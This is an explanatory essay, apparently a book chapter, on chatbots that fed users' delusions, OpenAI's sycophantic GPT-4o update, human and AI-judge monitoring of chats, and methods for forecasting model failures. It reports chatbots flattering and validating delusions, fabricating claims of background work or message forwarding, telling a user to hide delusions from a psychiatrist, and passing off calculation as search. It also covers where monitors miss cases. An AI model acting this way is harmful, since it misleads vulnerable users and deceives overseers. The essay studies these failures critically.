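This is the Impostor effect in the wider sense described earlier, a false impression of what a system can do. It is especially harmful here because a user who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. Adler mentions another distressed user, who believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. He recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly.

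Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. He described the weapons and the calls to government agencies, offered the transcripts, and warned that others might not get out before they came to harm. After an automated screening message, he received a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. He wrote back that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply was a generic message about factual errors that encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote again and attached files of excerpts, but OpenAI still did not address the details.

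Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, which receives an enormous number of messages and employs many support staff with no training in handling a crisis. But Brooks had done the hard part of the monitoring himself by finding a dangerous conversation, diagnosing the problem and sending in the evidence, so OpenAI only had to read it. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a similar problem with reports of harmful content.

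### Why the model kept agreeing

Developers train assistants partly on signs of what users like, such as a thumbs-up, and people like to hear that they are right. A small example shows how the balance can tip. Suppose training scores each reply by a mixture of its accuracy and the user's approval, with weight w on approval:

score = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval

An honest reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval.

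| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher once the weight w exceeds about 29%. An engineer who raises w past that point because users seem happier will get flattery, even if nobody intended it.

This explains why a model might agree too readily with a first message, but not why the claims kept growing. The growth is a case of drift, a gradual change in a model's behaviour over a long conversation. As with loops, the model's earlier replies become part of its input, so a transcript full of excited agreement makes more of it likely. Suppose a model is equally likely to agree or object at the start, and each agreement so far adds 0.05 to the raw score for agreeing again. At temperature 1, the probability of agreement after k agreements is:

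P(agree) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.05k))

This is 50% at the start, 73% after 20 agreements and 99.3% after 100. Brooks changed too, responding to the encouragement with bolder ideas that the model then had to continue from.

The numbers are invented, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. It did so after the parents of Adam Raine sued the company in August 2025. Raine, a California teenager, had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for weeks before his death. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* gives two technical reasons for the degradation. When a chat becomes too long for the model to process, the system drops the oldest messages. The network also compares every token with every other, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes 100 times as many comparisons as one of 1,000. The lost messages could well matter,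 but the extra computation raises the operator's costs and doesn't by itself explain why a model would become more agreeable.

Psychiatric evidence suggests that such delusions develop gradually. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), which reproduces an investigation by The Observer, reports that Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues found a common pattern in these cases. People begin with practical questions, come to trust the chatbot, and then move on to personal or philosophical subjects, where it keeps validating them. Crisis helplines, the usual safeguard, are meant for moments of acute danger, but a conversation like this may never include an obvious one.

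### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had recently had a public problem with sycophancy. In spring 2025, it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, engineers made many versions with slightly different training and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these versions by giving them to some users and comparing the results. Users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

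HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Staff opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures and released HH on Friday, 25 April.

Users complained at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Other replies were dangerous, such as one congratulating a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family. OpenAI decided on Sunday to withdraw the update and rolled it back four days after its release, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

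The company concluded that it had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. It also admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An A/B test is badly suited to finding this kind of harm, because a user being drawn into a delusion, as Brooks was, will probably rate the replies highly and return every day, and so appear satisfied.

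OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released HH, although it had identified the behaviour as one to avoid. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The only warning came from reviewers who had talked to the model and disliked its tone. Their warning supports the use of human judgement but also shows its limits, since they had no power to stop the release.

Withdrawing HH did not solve the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Brooks's conversation took place in May, so he was probably talking to GG rather than HH.

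In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users said they had lost a friend, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it in February 2026. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, so the incentive that had favoured HH remained.

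### Shorter conversations and safer models

Microsoft had encountered this kind of drift two years earlier. In February 2023 it added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine, and in long conversations the bot made threats and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five exchanges and each user to 50 exchanges a day, and relaxed the limits over the following months.

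This remedy needs no understanding of what goes wrong. In the example above, where each agreement makes the next one likelier, five agreements would raise the probability of another only from 50% to 56%. But the limit also stops people who are editing a long document or working through a difficult problem, and a determined user can simply start again. (Character.AI, whose users role-play with chatbots, later restricted open-ended chats for minors.)

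A milder version is to suggest a break. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not establish that heavy use caused those outcomes, as lonely people may also talk to a chatbot more. The researchers proposed encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea lapsed for months. ChatGPT now suggests such breaks.

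Adler recommends nudging users to start a new chat, as do Laban and colleagues when a model has got lost in a task. A fresh start may partly explain why Gemini could help Brooks, since it had not spent three weeks agreeing with him. However, a new chat is a less complete fresh start if the chatbot remembers earlier chats, as ChatGPT can.

Research from 2026 suggests that a long conversation is not harmful in itself. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, and colleagues tested how five models responded to a simulated user who became increasingly delusional. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions and sometimes added to them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe and became safer as the conversation went on. Nicholls says the extra context helped them recognise a person in crisis.

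The same long transcript can thus make one model more agreeable and another more cautious, depending on its training. An earlier Gemini had helped free Brooks from his delusion, but the newer one in this test told the user to hide the delusions from a psychiatrist, so users should not trust a model because of its brand. Google has since updated Gemini, and Nicholls says the new version appears safer. Grok often treated disturbing messages as role-play without checking whether the user was playing. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* quotes Grok telling the user that "slipping is the point".

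The study can't show how often such conversations happen, because a simulated user follows the researchers' plan, whereas a real one might leave, argue or switch to another chatbot. The researchers also tested models that have since been replaced by their developers. But the study does show that drift into delusion is avoidable. After GPT-5 came out, Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who directs a lab at Stanford, praised its advice but found that it still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. If both assessments are right, OpenAI made its models considerably better at this between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

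OpenAI has also tried to carry relevant context forward in short safety summaries that inform later replies. OpenAI reports that in its own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make the model treat a healthy user as a patient, or miss someone who needs help.

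### Who was watching

In May 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, so they weren't looking for people like Brooks. Adler told Nolan that people hope someone is watching for the worst cases, but that the human safeguards had apparently failed in Brooks's case. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards with the help of mental health experts.

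Since then OpenAI has added human review for certain dangers. When its systems detect a user who is planning to hurt someone else, they send the conversation to a small team that can ban the account, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that adults can also name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. The review happens after the fact, but the notification can still help the user whose conversation raised the alarm. The option covers only people who signed up, so someone in Brooks's position would have had to do so before the delusion took hold.

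Parents can receive alerts if their children indicate plans to harm themselves. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that these alerts had failed.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews the worst conversations but cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to search. OpenAI's own estimates may explain why. In a sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5, the company found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week. This counts everyone who showed signs, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them. OpenAI calls the estimates uncertain, and a member of its advisory council on well-being told The Observer that the council did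 not know how the company had reached them.

At ten minutes per person, checking those people would take about 2,300 reviewers working 40 hours a week on nothing else. That assumes a program identifies exactly the right people. If it instead caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 8.5 million people a week, only 6% of them correctly, and the company would need some 35,000 reviewers. Ten minutes is also very little for a case like Brooks's, whose whole transcript would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

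A delay in review matters more when the harm develops quickly. Brooks's beliefs grew over weeks, so a competent reviewer who reached his conversation even five days late could still have spared him much of the harm. Even a one-day delay would have been too long to help Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective disorder. He came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software, and on 25 April 2025 he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. ChatGPT at first appeared to encourage his anger, and only later urged him to get help. The police shot him dead the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

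### Privacy and the strain on reviewers

OpenAI has a small team that handles dangerous chats, but far more people read chats for the company. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of contractors read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies, partly to make it less sycophantic. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. This work could help prevent another case like Brooks's, but it is meant to train later models, so it can't replace someone who can respond to an emergency.

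Large-scale reading of conversations also reduces users' privacy. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. People use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend, and a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor reading them. In Europe, companies may have to tell users about this. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects the data is responsible for informing users, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

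If names have been removed from a chat, a contractor who recognises a crisis in it cannot contact the user, so a company that wants its reviewers to intervene must keep some way of identifying people. If users know this, some may stop confiding in the chatbot, including people who have nobody else to talk to. A system that asks for consent beforehand, like Trusted Contact, avoids part of this problem but misses most users.

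Reviewing can also hurt the reviewers. Sarah, a former reviewer in the Pulitzer Center's account, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI relied on outsourced workers to label toxic text so that the company could filter it. Perrigo (2023) described their difficult conditions in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. More reviewers would improve coverage but also expose more people to this material.

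### AI judges in place of human readers

OpenAI now has language models read conversations too. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes "AI judges" that search old chats for signs that the user's mood got worse, reason about whether ChatGPT did anything to cause it, quote their evidence and rate the severity from 0 to 7. Other steps group the findings into common themes. The judges have read millions of conversations in many languages, which would cost too much to do with human readers.

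Some of what they found would be easy to miss in a single message. ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to do more, until the user asked it to stop. In another conversation it said it would work in the background, gave delivery times and reported progress, then said hours later that it could not do the job. Brooks met the same sort of fabrication when he tried to report his case. Here a program caught it, though no one had written a rule against it.

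Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. A worsening mood is therefore a useful clue, but judges who checked only those conversations could miss most violations. Suppose the mood worsens in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 2% of those break a rule, compared with 1% of the rest. The first group then contains 20 violations and the other 9,000 conversations contain 90, so the judges would find at most 18% of the total.

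A search for falling mood works well when a chatbot annoys or discourages people, but less well when it delights them with something false. For most of those three weeks, ChatGPT was telling Brooks that he was a genius, and he may have sounded excited far more often than upset. The search might have picked up his growing fear about the world's infrastructure, but a judge would be more likely to catch such a case if it also looked for the over-validation that Adler measured.

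The judges' accuracy improved with each generation of model. OpenAI tested them on a mixture of real chats and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which human experts had labelled. GPT-5 found more of the real problems than the older o3 and o1, and its severity ratings were closer to the experts'. Bad behaviour is rarer in ordinary traffic than in the test, so a larger share of the judges' flags would be false in normal use. A judge may also have the same blind spots as a closely related model whose replies it checks, so people still need to read some of the conversations it marks as harmless.

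Using software reduces the number of strangers who read a chat but does not remove the privacy problem. The judges analyze only conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who opt out gain privacy but lose this form of monitoring. The method also runs on past conversations, so it mainly benefits later users. OpenAI says the findings can inform escalation where appropriate, but a judge that identified a user in Brooks's situation would help him only if it analyzed the chat while he was still writing and someone at the company acted on the result.

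OpenAI has mainly responded by making the model safer, so that fewer conversations need intervention. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. If the number of sensitive conversations stayed the same, 20% to 35% of the earlier failures would remain. A safer model reaches every user immediately and doesn't require anyone to read private chats, so it is a stronger first defence than a small team with a backlog. Reviewers and judges are still needed to deal with the remaining failures and to check the company's own measurements.

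## Attempts to forecast when a model will fail

Reviewers could do more good if they knew in advance which conversations would go wrong, or at least how many. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, gives the standard reasons for doubting that anyone can know this. It argues that developers can predict how well a model will perform on average, but not what it will be able to do or what it will write.

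### Predictable averages and surprising outputs

The predictable part of a model's performance is its loss, the average of −log p over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters. It follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about the same percentage. A company can therefore estimate a bigger model's loss before paying to train it.

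As models grow, their average prediction error over a large body of text can fall smoothly while a single skill appears abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

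A model's skill may go unnoticed until someone tries the right input. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get the game to discuss any topic. The researchers asked their own models to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, a task nobody had designed them for. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that covers the same defendants. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a wider gap than COMPAS's 1.92. The researchers oppose using language models for this purpose, and argued that both the skill and the bias had appeared without anyone looking for them.

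Even a clear request can produce an unexpected output. When the researchers asked an assistant to tell them something offensive, it instead listed offences by other AI systems and got the details wrong.

The jump in three-digit addition accuracy may partly reflect the scoring, which counts an answer only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability q, it scores q³. As q rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, the score rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%, so someone tracking per-digit accuracy might have predicted the jump. The group's finding that toxicity rose with model size does not hold generally. GPT-3 was about as toxic as the much smaller GPT-2 in the RealToxicityPrompts experiment, and assistant training reduces toxicity.

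The argument about open-ended inputs and outputs has held up well, as Grok's hateful posts in July 2025 showed. But other forecasts may still be possible even when no one can predict a particular output. Researchers have tried to estimate how often language models will fail and to detect individual failures shortly before they happen.

### A formula for the tipping point

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, want to forecast when a single response will turn bad. They study attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. A large model has dozens of layers, each with many attention "heads". Their 2025 paper, *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derives an exact formula for a single, simplified head.

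In this simplified model, every piece of text is a vector, a list of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow. To take the dot product of two vectors, one multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the results. The dot product is large when the arrows are long and point in similar directions. Let A be a harmless prompt, B a good output and D a bad one. Each letter can stand for a word or a group of phrases with similar meanings.

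At each step, the head takes the dot product of the latest item with every item so far, and gives an item with dot product s a weight of e^s. It then takes the weighted average of the items' vectors to get a context vector c, which summarises the conversation. The next output is the candidate with the largest dot product with c.

Suppose the head has produced n good outputs after the prompt. The latest item is then B, so the context vector is:

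c = (e^(A·B) A + n e^(B·B) B) / (e^(A·B) + n e^(B·B))

The bad output wins once c·D is larger than c·B. The denominator is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

n e^(B·B) (B·D − B·B) > e^(A·B) (A·B − A·D)

The right-hand side is the prompt's pull towards the good output, which stays fixed. The left-hand side is the pull towards the bad output, which grows with every good output if B·D is larger than B·B. The two are equal at the tipping point:

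n* = [(A·B − A·D) / (B·D − B·B)] × e^(A·B − B·B)

The number of good outputs before the first bad one is n*, rounded up to a whole number. If the prompt matches D better than B, the first output is bad. If the prompt matches B better and B·B is larger than B·D, the good output keeps reinforcing itself and the text never turns bad.

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, give an example that works in two dimensions, with A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500). The dot products are A·B = 0.314, A·D = 0.171, B·B = 0.672 and B·D = 0.710. The formula gives (0.143 / 0.038) × e^(−0.358), or about 2.6, so there should be three good outputs before the first bad one. Working through the steps confirms this:

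| Good outputs so far | Prompt's share of the weight | Match with good (c·B) | Match with bad (c·D) | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.314 | 0.171 | Good |
| 1 | 41% | 0.525 | 0.488 | Good |
| 2 | 26% | 0.580 | 0.571 | Good |
| 3 | 19% | 0.605 | 0.608 | Bad |

The prompt was suppressing the bad output, and each new good output diluted the prompt's influence. If the user includes the prompt twice, its influence doubles and n* becomes six. Polite words such as "please" should make almost no difference, because they have little to do with either output and their dot products with both are close to zero.

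The head always picks the best match, so the prompt and the training determine the tipping point before the first word appears. But a model can tip after a good start only if the good output (B) matches the bad output (D) better than it matches itself, which requires D to be a longer vector than B. D is longer in this example (1.0 against 0.82), but it need not be in other models, so the formula cannot show that every model will tip eventually.

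### Tests on real models

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, tested the formula on six raw models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. They used three loaded questions, including "Is the Earth flat?" and "Are vaccines dangerous?". For each question, they ran six acceptable and six unacceptable phrases through each model and averaged the vectors from its second-to-last layer to get B and D. They then predicted whether the output would turn bad immediately or later.

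The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases. Always answering "immediately" would have been right in 13, because small raw models tend to go wrong at once on such questions. A forecaster with a 13-in-18 chance of being right each time would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time, so the improvement could be luck. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (2026), the version in the journal PNAS Nexus, reports in its abstract a 94% success rate for "non-ambiguous cases", which matches the 15 out of 16 that the earlier paper reports after leaving out two borderline cases.

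*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) added Pythia-12B, a raw model with 12 billion parameters, and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. It compared this result with a coin toss, which is easier to beat than always answering "immediately".

They also used vectors to judge the outcome, counting a text as bad once it matched D at least as well as it matched B. To check this method, they had a language model classify the sentences by meaning for the six smaller models, and manual labels agreed with its classifications. Judging by vectors and judging by meaning gave the same result in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" and "The Earth is flat" have similar vectors because they share most of their words.

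### From one head to a whole model

Johnson and Huo argue that extra layers strengthen the mechanism. In Pythia-12B, they tracked how much better the conversation matched the bad answer than the good one. By the last layers, this gap had grown to 405 times its early size for a question about the flat Earth, compared with 25 times for "What is the capital of France?". They also built a complete network layer with ten heads and random settings and ran it 50 times. It tipped in every run, after an average of 5.1 steps, while the simple formula predicted four. This suggests that the added components need not remove the effect, though the test did not use a trained model.

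Training is a bigger obstacle. Johnson and Huo concede that training a model as an assistant could move B and D so far apart that tipping becomes impossible for a given topic, though they expect new topics and hostile prompts to make it possible again. They could not calculate the formula for commercial chatbots, whose vectors are not public, so they compared its general features with tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Testers posed as users planning violent attacks, and the share of harmful responses ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. All ten chatbots presumably rely on attention, so the difference must come largely from training and other safeguards.

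Researchers at Stanford collected the largest data set in *Fusion-fission forecasts*, which consists of chats from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to see what came before the undesirable ones. They report odds ratios, where 1 means no relationship. The odds ratio was 4.7 for the share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation and 2.7 for an undesirable message from the user just before the reply. For the length of the conversation it was 1.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

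These results fit their theory, and they had published a version of it 11 months before the data came out. But the analysis used message labels, not vectors, so it did not test the formula. The simpler account of drift, in which a model tends to continue whatever is already in its transcript, also predicts that bad replies will follow bad replies. And since everyone in the data set reported harm, the data cannot show which users are at risk.

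Later work used a larger model but looked only at repetition. Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, found a direction in the vectors of Llama-3.1-70B that tracks how repetitive its text is. Its rank correlation with repetition on 140 new texts was 0.93, or 0.57 after they controlled for temperature. Pushing the model along this direction made it repeat itself more, which suggests a causal role. However, they averaged the signal over the whole text, so the correlation does not show that the signal gives early warning.

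*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extends the theory to any number of layers and refers to the "massive over-simplifications" of the single-head version. It also suggests that many AI failures are a "foreseeable engineering risk", which could matter in court. Twenty-one cases on raw models are too few to support that claim about foreseeability. No published test has shown the formula predicting a dangerous reply from a current commercial assistant before the reply appeared.

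If the formula did work on such systems, an operator would need only a few extra dot products per token to use it, and could recalculate n* after every message. But someone would first have to write down examples of good and bad outputs, so the alarm would cover only failures that people had thought of. Some failures also depend on facts outside the conversation. Telling a user "You have made a major discovery" is fine if it is true, but it was terrible for Allan Brooks, who had not made one.

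### Expected failures at scale

Forecasting how often a model will fail is a different problem, and in some ways an easier one. If a model gives N replies and a fraction r of them are failures, the expected number of failures is:

expected failures = N × r

A model that fails an average of once per 100,000 replies and produces ten million replies a day will average 100 failures a day. This average is the same whether the failures are spread evenly or bunched together.

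A tester would need about 300,000 independent replies without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below one in 100,000. Even that limit is not strict enough for severe harms. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concerns probabilities as low as one in a billion, which are impractical to estimate by ordinary sampling.

### Predicting the worst query from a small test

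In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than a single reply, which shows only whether the model failed that time. The probability varies widely between queries.

The more queries users send, the riskier the worst one is likely to be. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows a power law:

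−log p = K × n^(−k)

The constants K and k depend on the model and the behaviour. The group estimated them by fitting a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test, then extended the line. The method draws on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in 10^6, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. Under the law, it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

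| Queries | Exponent | Chance of failure for the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A model that looked safe in the test could thus meet a query that makes it fail one time in 15.

To test the method, the group had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, seeking instructions for making it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all since superseded. To save money, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the token probabilities instead of sampling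 replies.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the group used 900 queries to make forecasts for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler statistical method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a developer overconfident.

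In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword indicating useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues did not check any forecast for millions of queries, because generating that many was too expensive. They expect the trend to continue, which is plausible, but ten data points are weak evidence for extending it so far. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their methods when one fails and ordinary users find new uses for a model.

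### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since tried to make test queries more like real ones. *Deployment Simulation* describes its method, in which a new model writes replies to past user conversations before its release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tested this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see real usage data.

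*OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (The Daily Pac, 2026) reports that the method's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of about ten. The method also found a new kind of misbehaviour, in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

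Replaying conversations is much more accurate than the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, but the problem is easier because the method counts behaviours common enough to appear in the sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the simulation becomes less precise as events get rarer. Developers therefore need to replay conversations to measure common failures and extrapolate to estimate rare, severe ones.

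### Where a forecast would send reviewers

An operator could use a forecast of the failure rate to decide how many reviewers to hire, but would have to rank conversations by risk to decide which ones they should read. Suppose 100 of a day's ten million replies are failures and the reviewers can read 100,000, or 1%. They would find one failure on average if they chose replies at random, but could find up to 50 if a forecast placed half of the failures in the riskiest 1% and they read those replies.

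Even then, reviewers would read 2,000 replies for every failure they caught. At 30 seconds per reply, this would take about 100 people working eight hours a day. But the operator could hold only those replies for approval and send the other 99% without delay. The other 50 failures would still reach users.

How to produce such a ranking is an open question. Elicitation probabilities could provide one, but sampling 100 replies to every live message would take about 100 times as much computation per message. The tipping-point formula would take little computation but is unproven on commercial assistants. For now, the most practical signal may be a conversation's history, such as the repeated flags on Brooks's chat, because undesirable replies in the Stanford data tended to follow other undesirable replies.

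## OpenAI's early limits on open-ended chatbots, and the argument for human review

OpenAI had no reliable way to forecast GPT-3's failures when it began offering the model to other developers in June 2020, so it controlled who could use it and for what. It kept the model on its own servers, and customers sent text through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and got back a continuation. OpenAI (2020) said this made it easier to respond to misuse, because it could cut off a customer's access but could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

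### Review before launch

During the API's private beta, OpenAI had to approve every application before it could go live. Its reviewers asked how risky the application was, who would use it, how the developer planned to deal with misuse and how open-ended it was. OpenAI called an application open-ended if people could easily use it to generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It considered such applications especially prone to misuse and listed ways to make them safer, such as filters, monitoring, limits on length or topic, and a design that "keeps a human in the loop".

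OpenAI required developers to add safeguards before launch. Human review was one option, but rate limits or user testing could also count, so an approved application could send out millions of replies that nobody had checked.

OpenAI's review was fairly light. Its request form asked for a video of up to two minutes per feature, showing how the application handled several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. The company usually replied within two business days. A program that mishandled one inappropriate input in ten would pass a demonstration with one such input nine times out of ten, even if the developer didn't choose a favorable one.

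OpenAI was most likely to approve narrow applications. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, told developers that the only way to know whether OpenAI would allow an application was to submit it. The book's sample program could answer questions only from a file the developer had prepared, and OpenAI's guidelines suggested that such a program was "almost always approvable".

Chatbots faced more restrictions. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone apparently on the company's staff explains that the guidelines limited chatbots to "a clear business or user-value purpose". The reply lists risks that worried OpenAI, including wrong answers in a medical emergency, encouragement of self-harm or gambling, and incitement to violence. The 2020 announcement contains no blanket ban on open-ended conversation, although some developers concluded that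 OpenAI had imposed one. Still, the developer of a bot meant to talk about anything would have struggled to show a narrow purpose.

Developers in the thread disagreed about whether this was reasonable. One argued that false statements by a character in a game would not mislead anyone about the real world, and suspected that OpenAI had banned romantic replies to avoid bad publicity. Another had built a general-knowledge bot without a content filter. It gave good travel tips for Hawaii, but when the developer asked whether certain racist words were racist, it answered no every time.

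### Project December

In 2020, Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer in California, opened Project December, an open-ended chatbot service, to the public. He ran it on GPT-3 for about a year before OpenAI stopped it. According to *The Jessica Simulation*, a San Francisco Chronicle story by Jason Fagone (2021), Rohrer was not supposed to have access to the GPT-3 private beta, but one of his Twitter followers sent him a login.

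GPT-3 was a raw model that continued text, so Rohrer wrote software that gave it a dialogue to continue. The software removed any lines the model wrote for the user and stopped a bot from repeating its own last message or echoing the user's. In an interview for the podcast DevNews, Rohrer said the dialogue format also reduced incoherence. On its own, the model might start a recipe for banana cream pie with eggs and sugar and end it with a ground-up mouse, but in a dialogue the user intervened every few sentences and kept it on the subject. Project December's users did some of a supervisor's work, although a user can also lead a model further astray, as Allan Brooks did during his three weeks with ChatGPT.

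For $5, anyone could talk to a built-in character, such as the friendly companion Samantha, or create a new one from a short description and a sample of its speech. In September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a 33-year-old Canadian writer, used this feature to imitate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died of liver disease eight years earlier. His first conversation with the chatbot lasted ten hours, and he returned to it over the following months.

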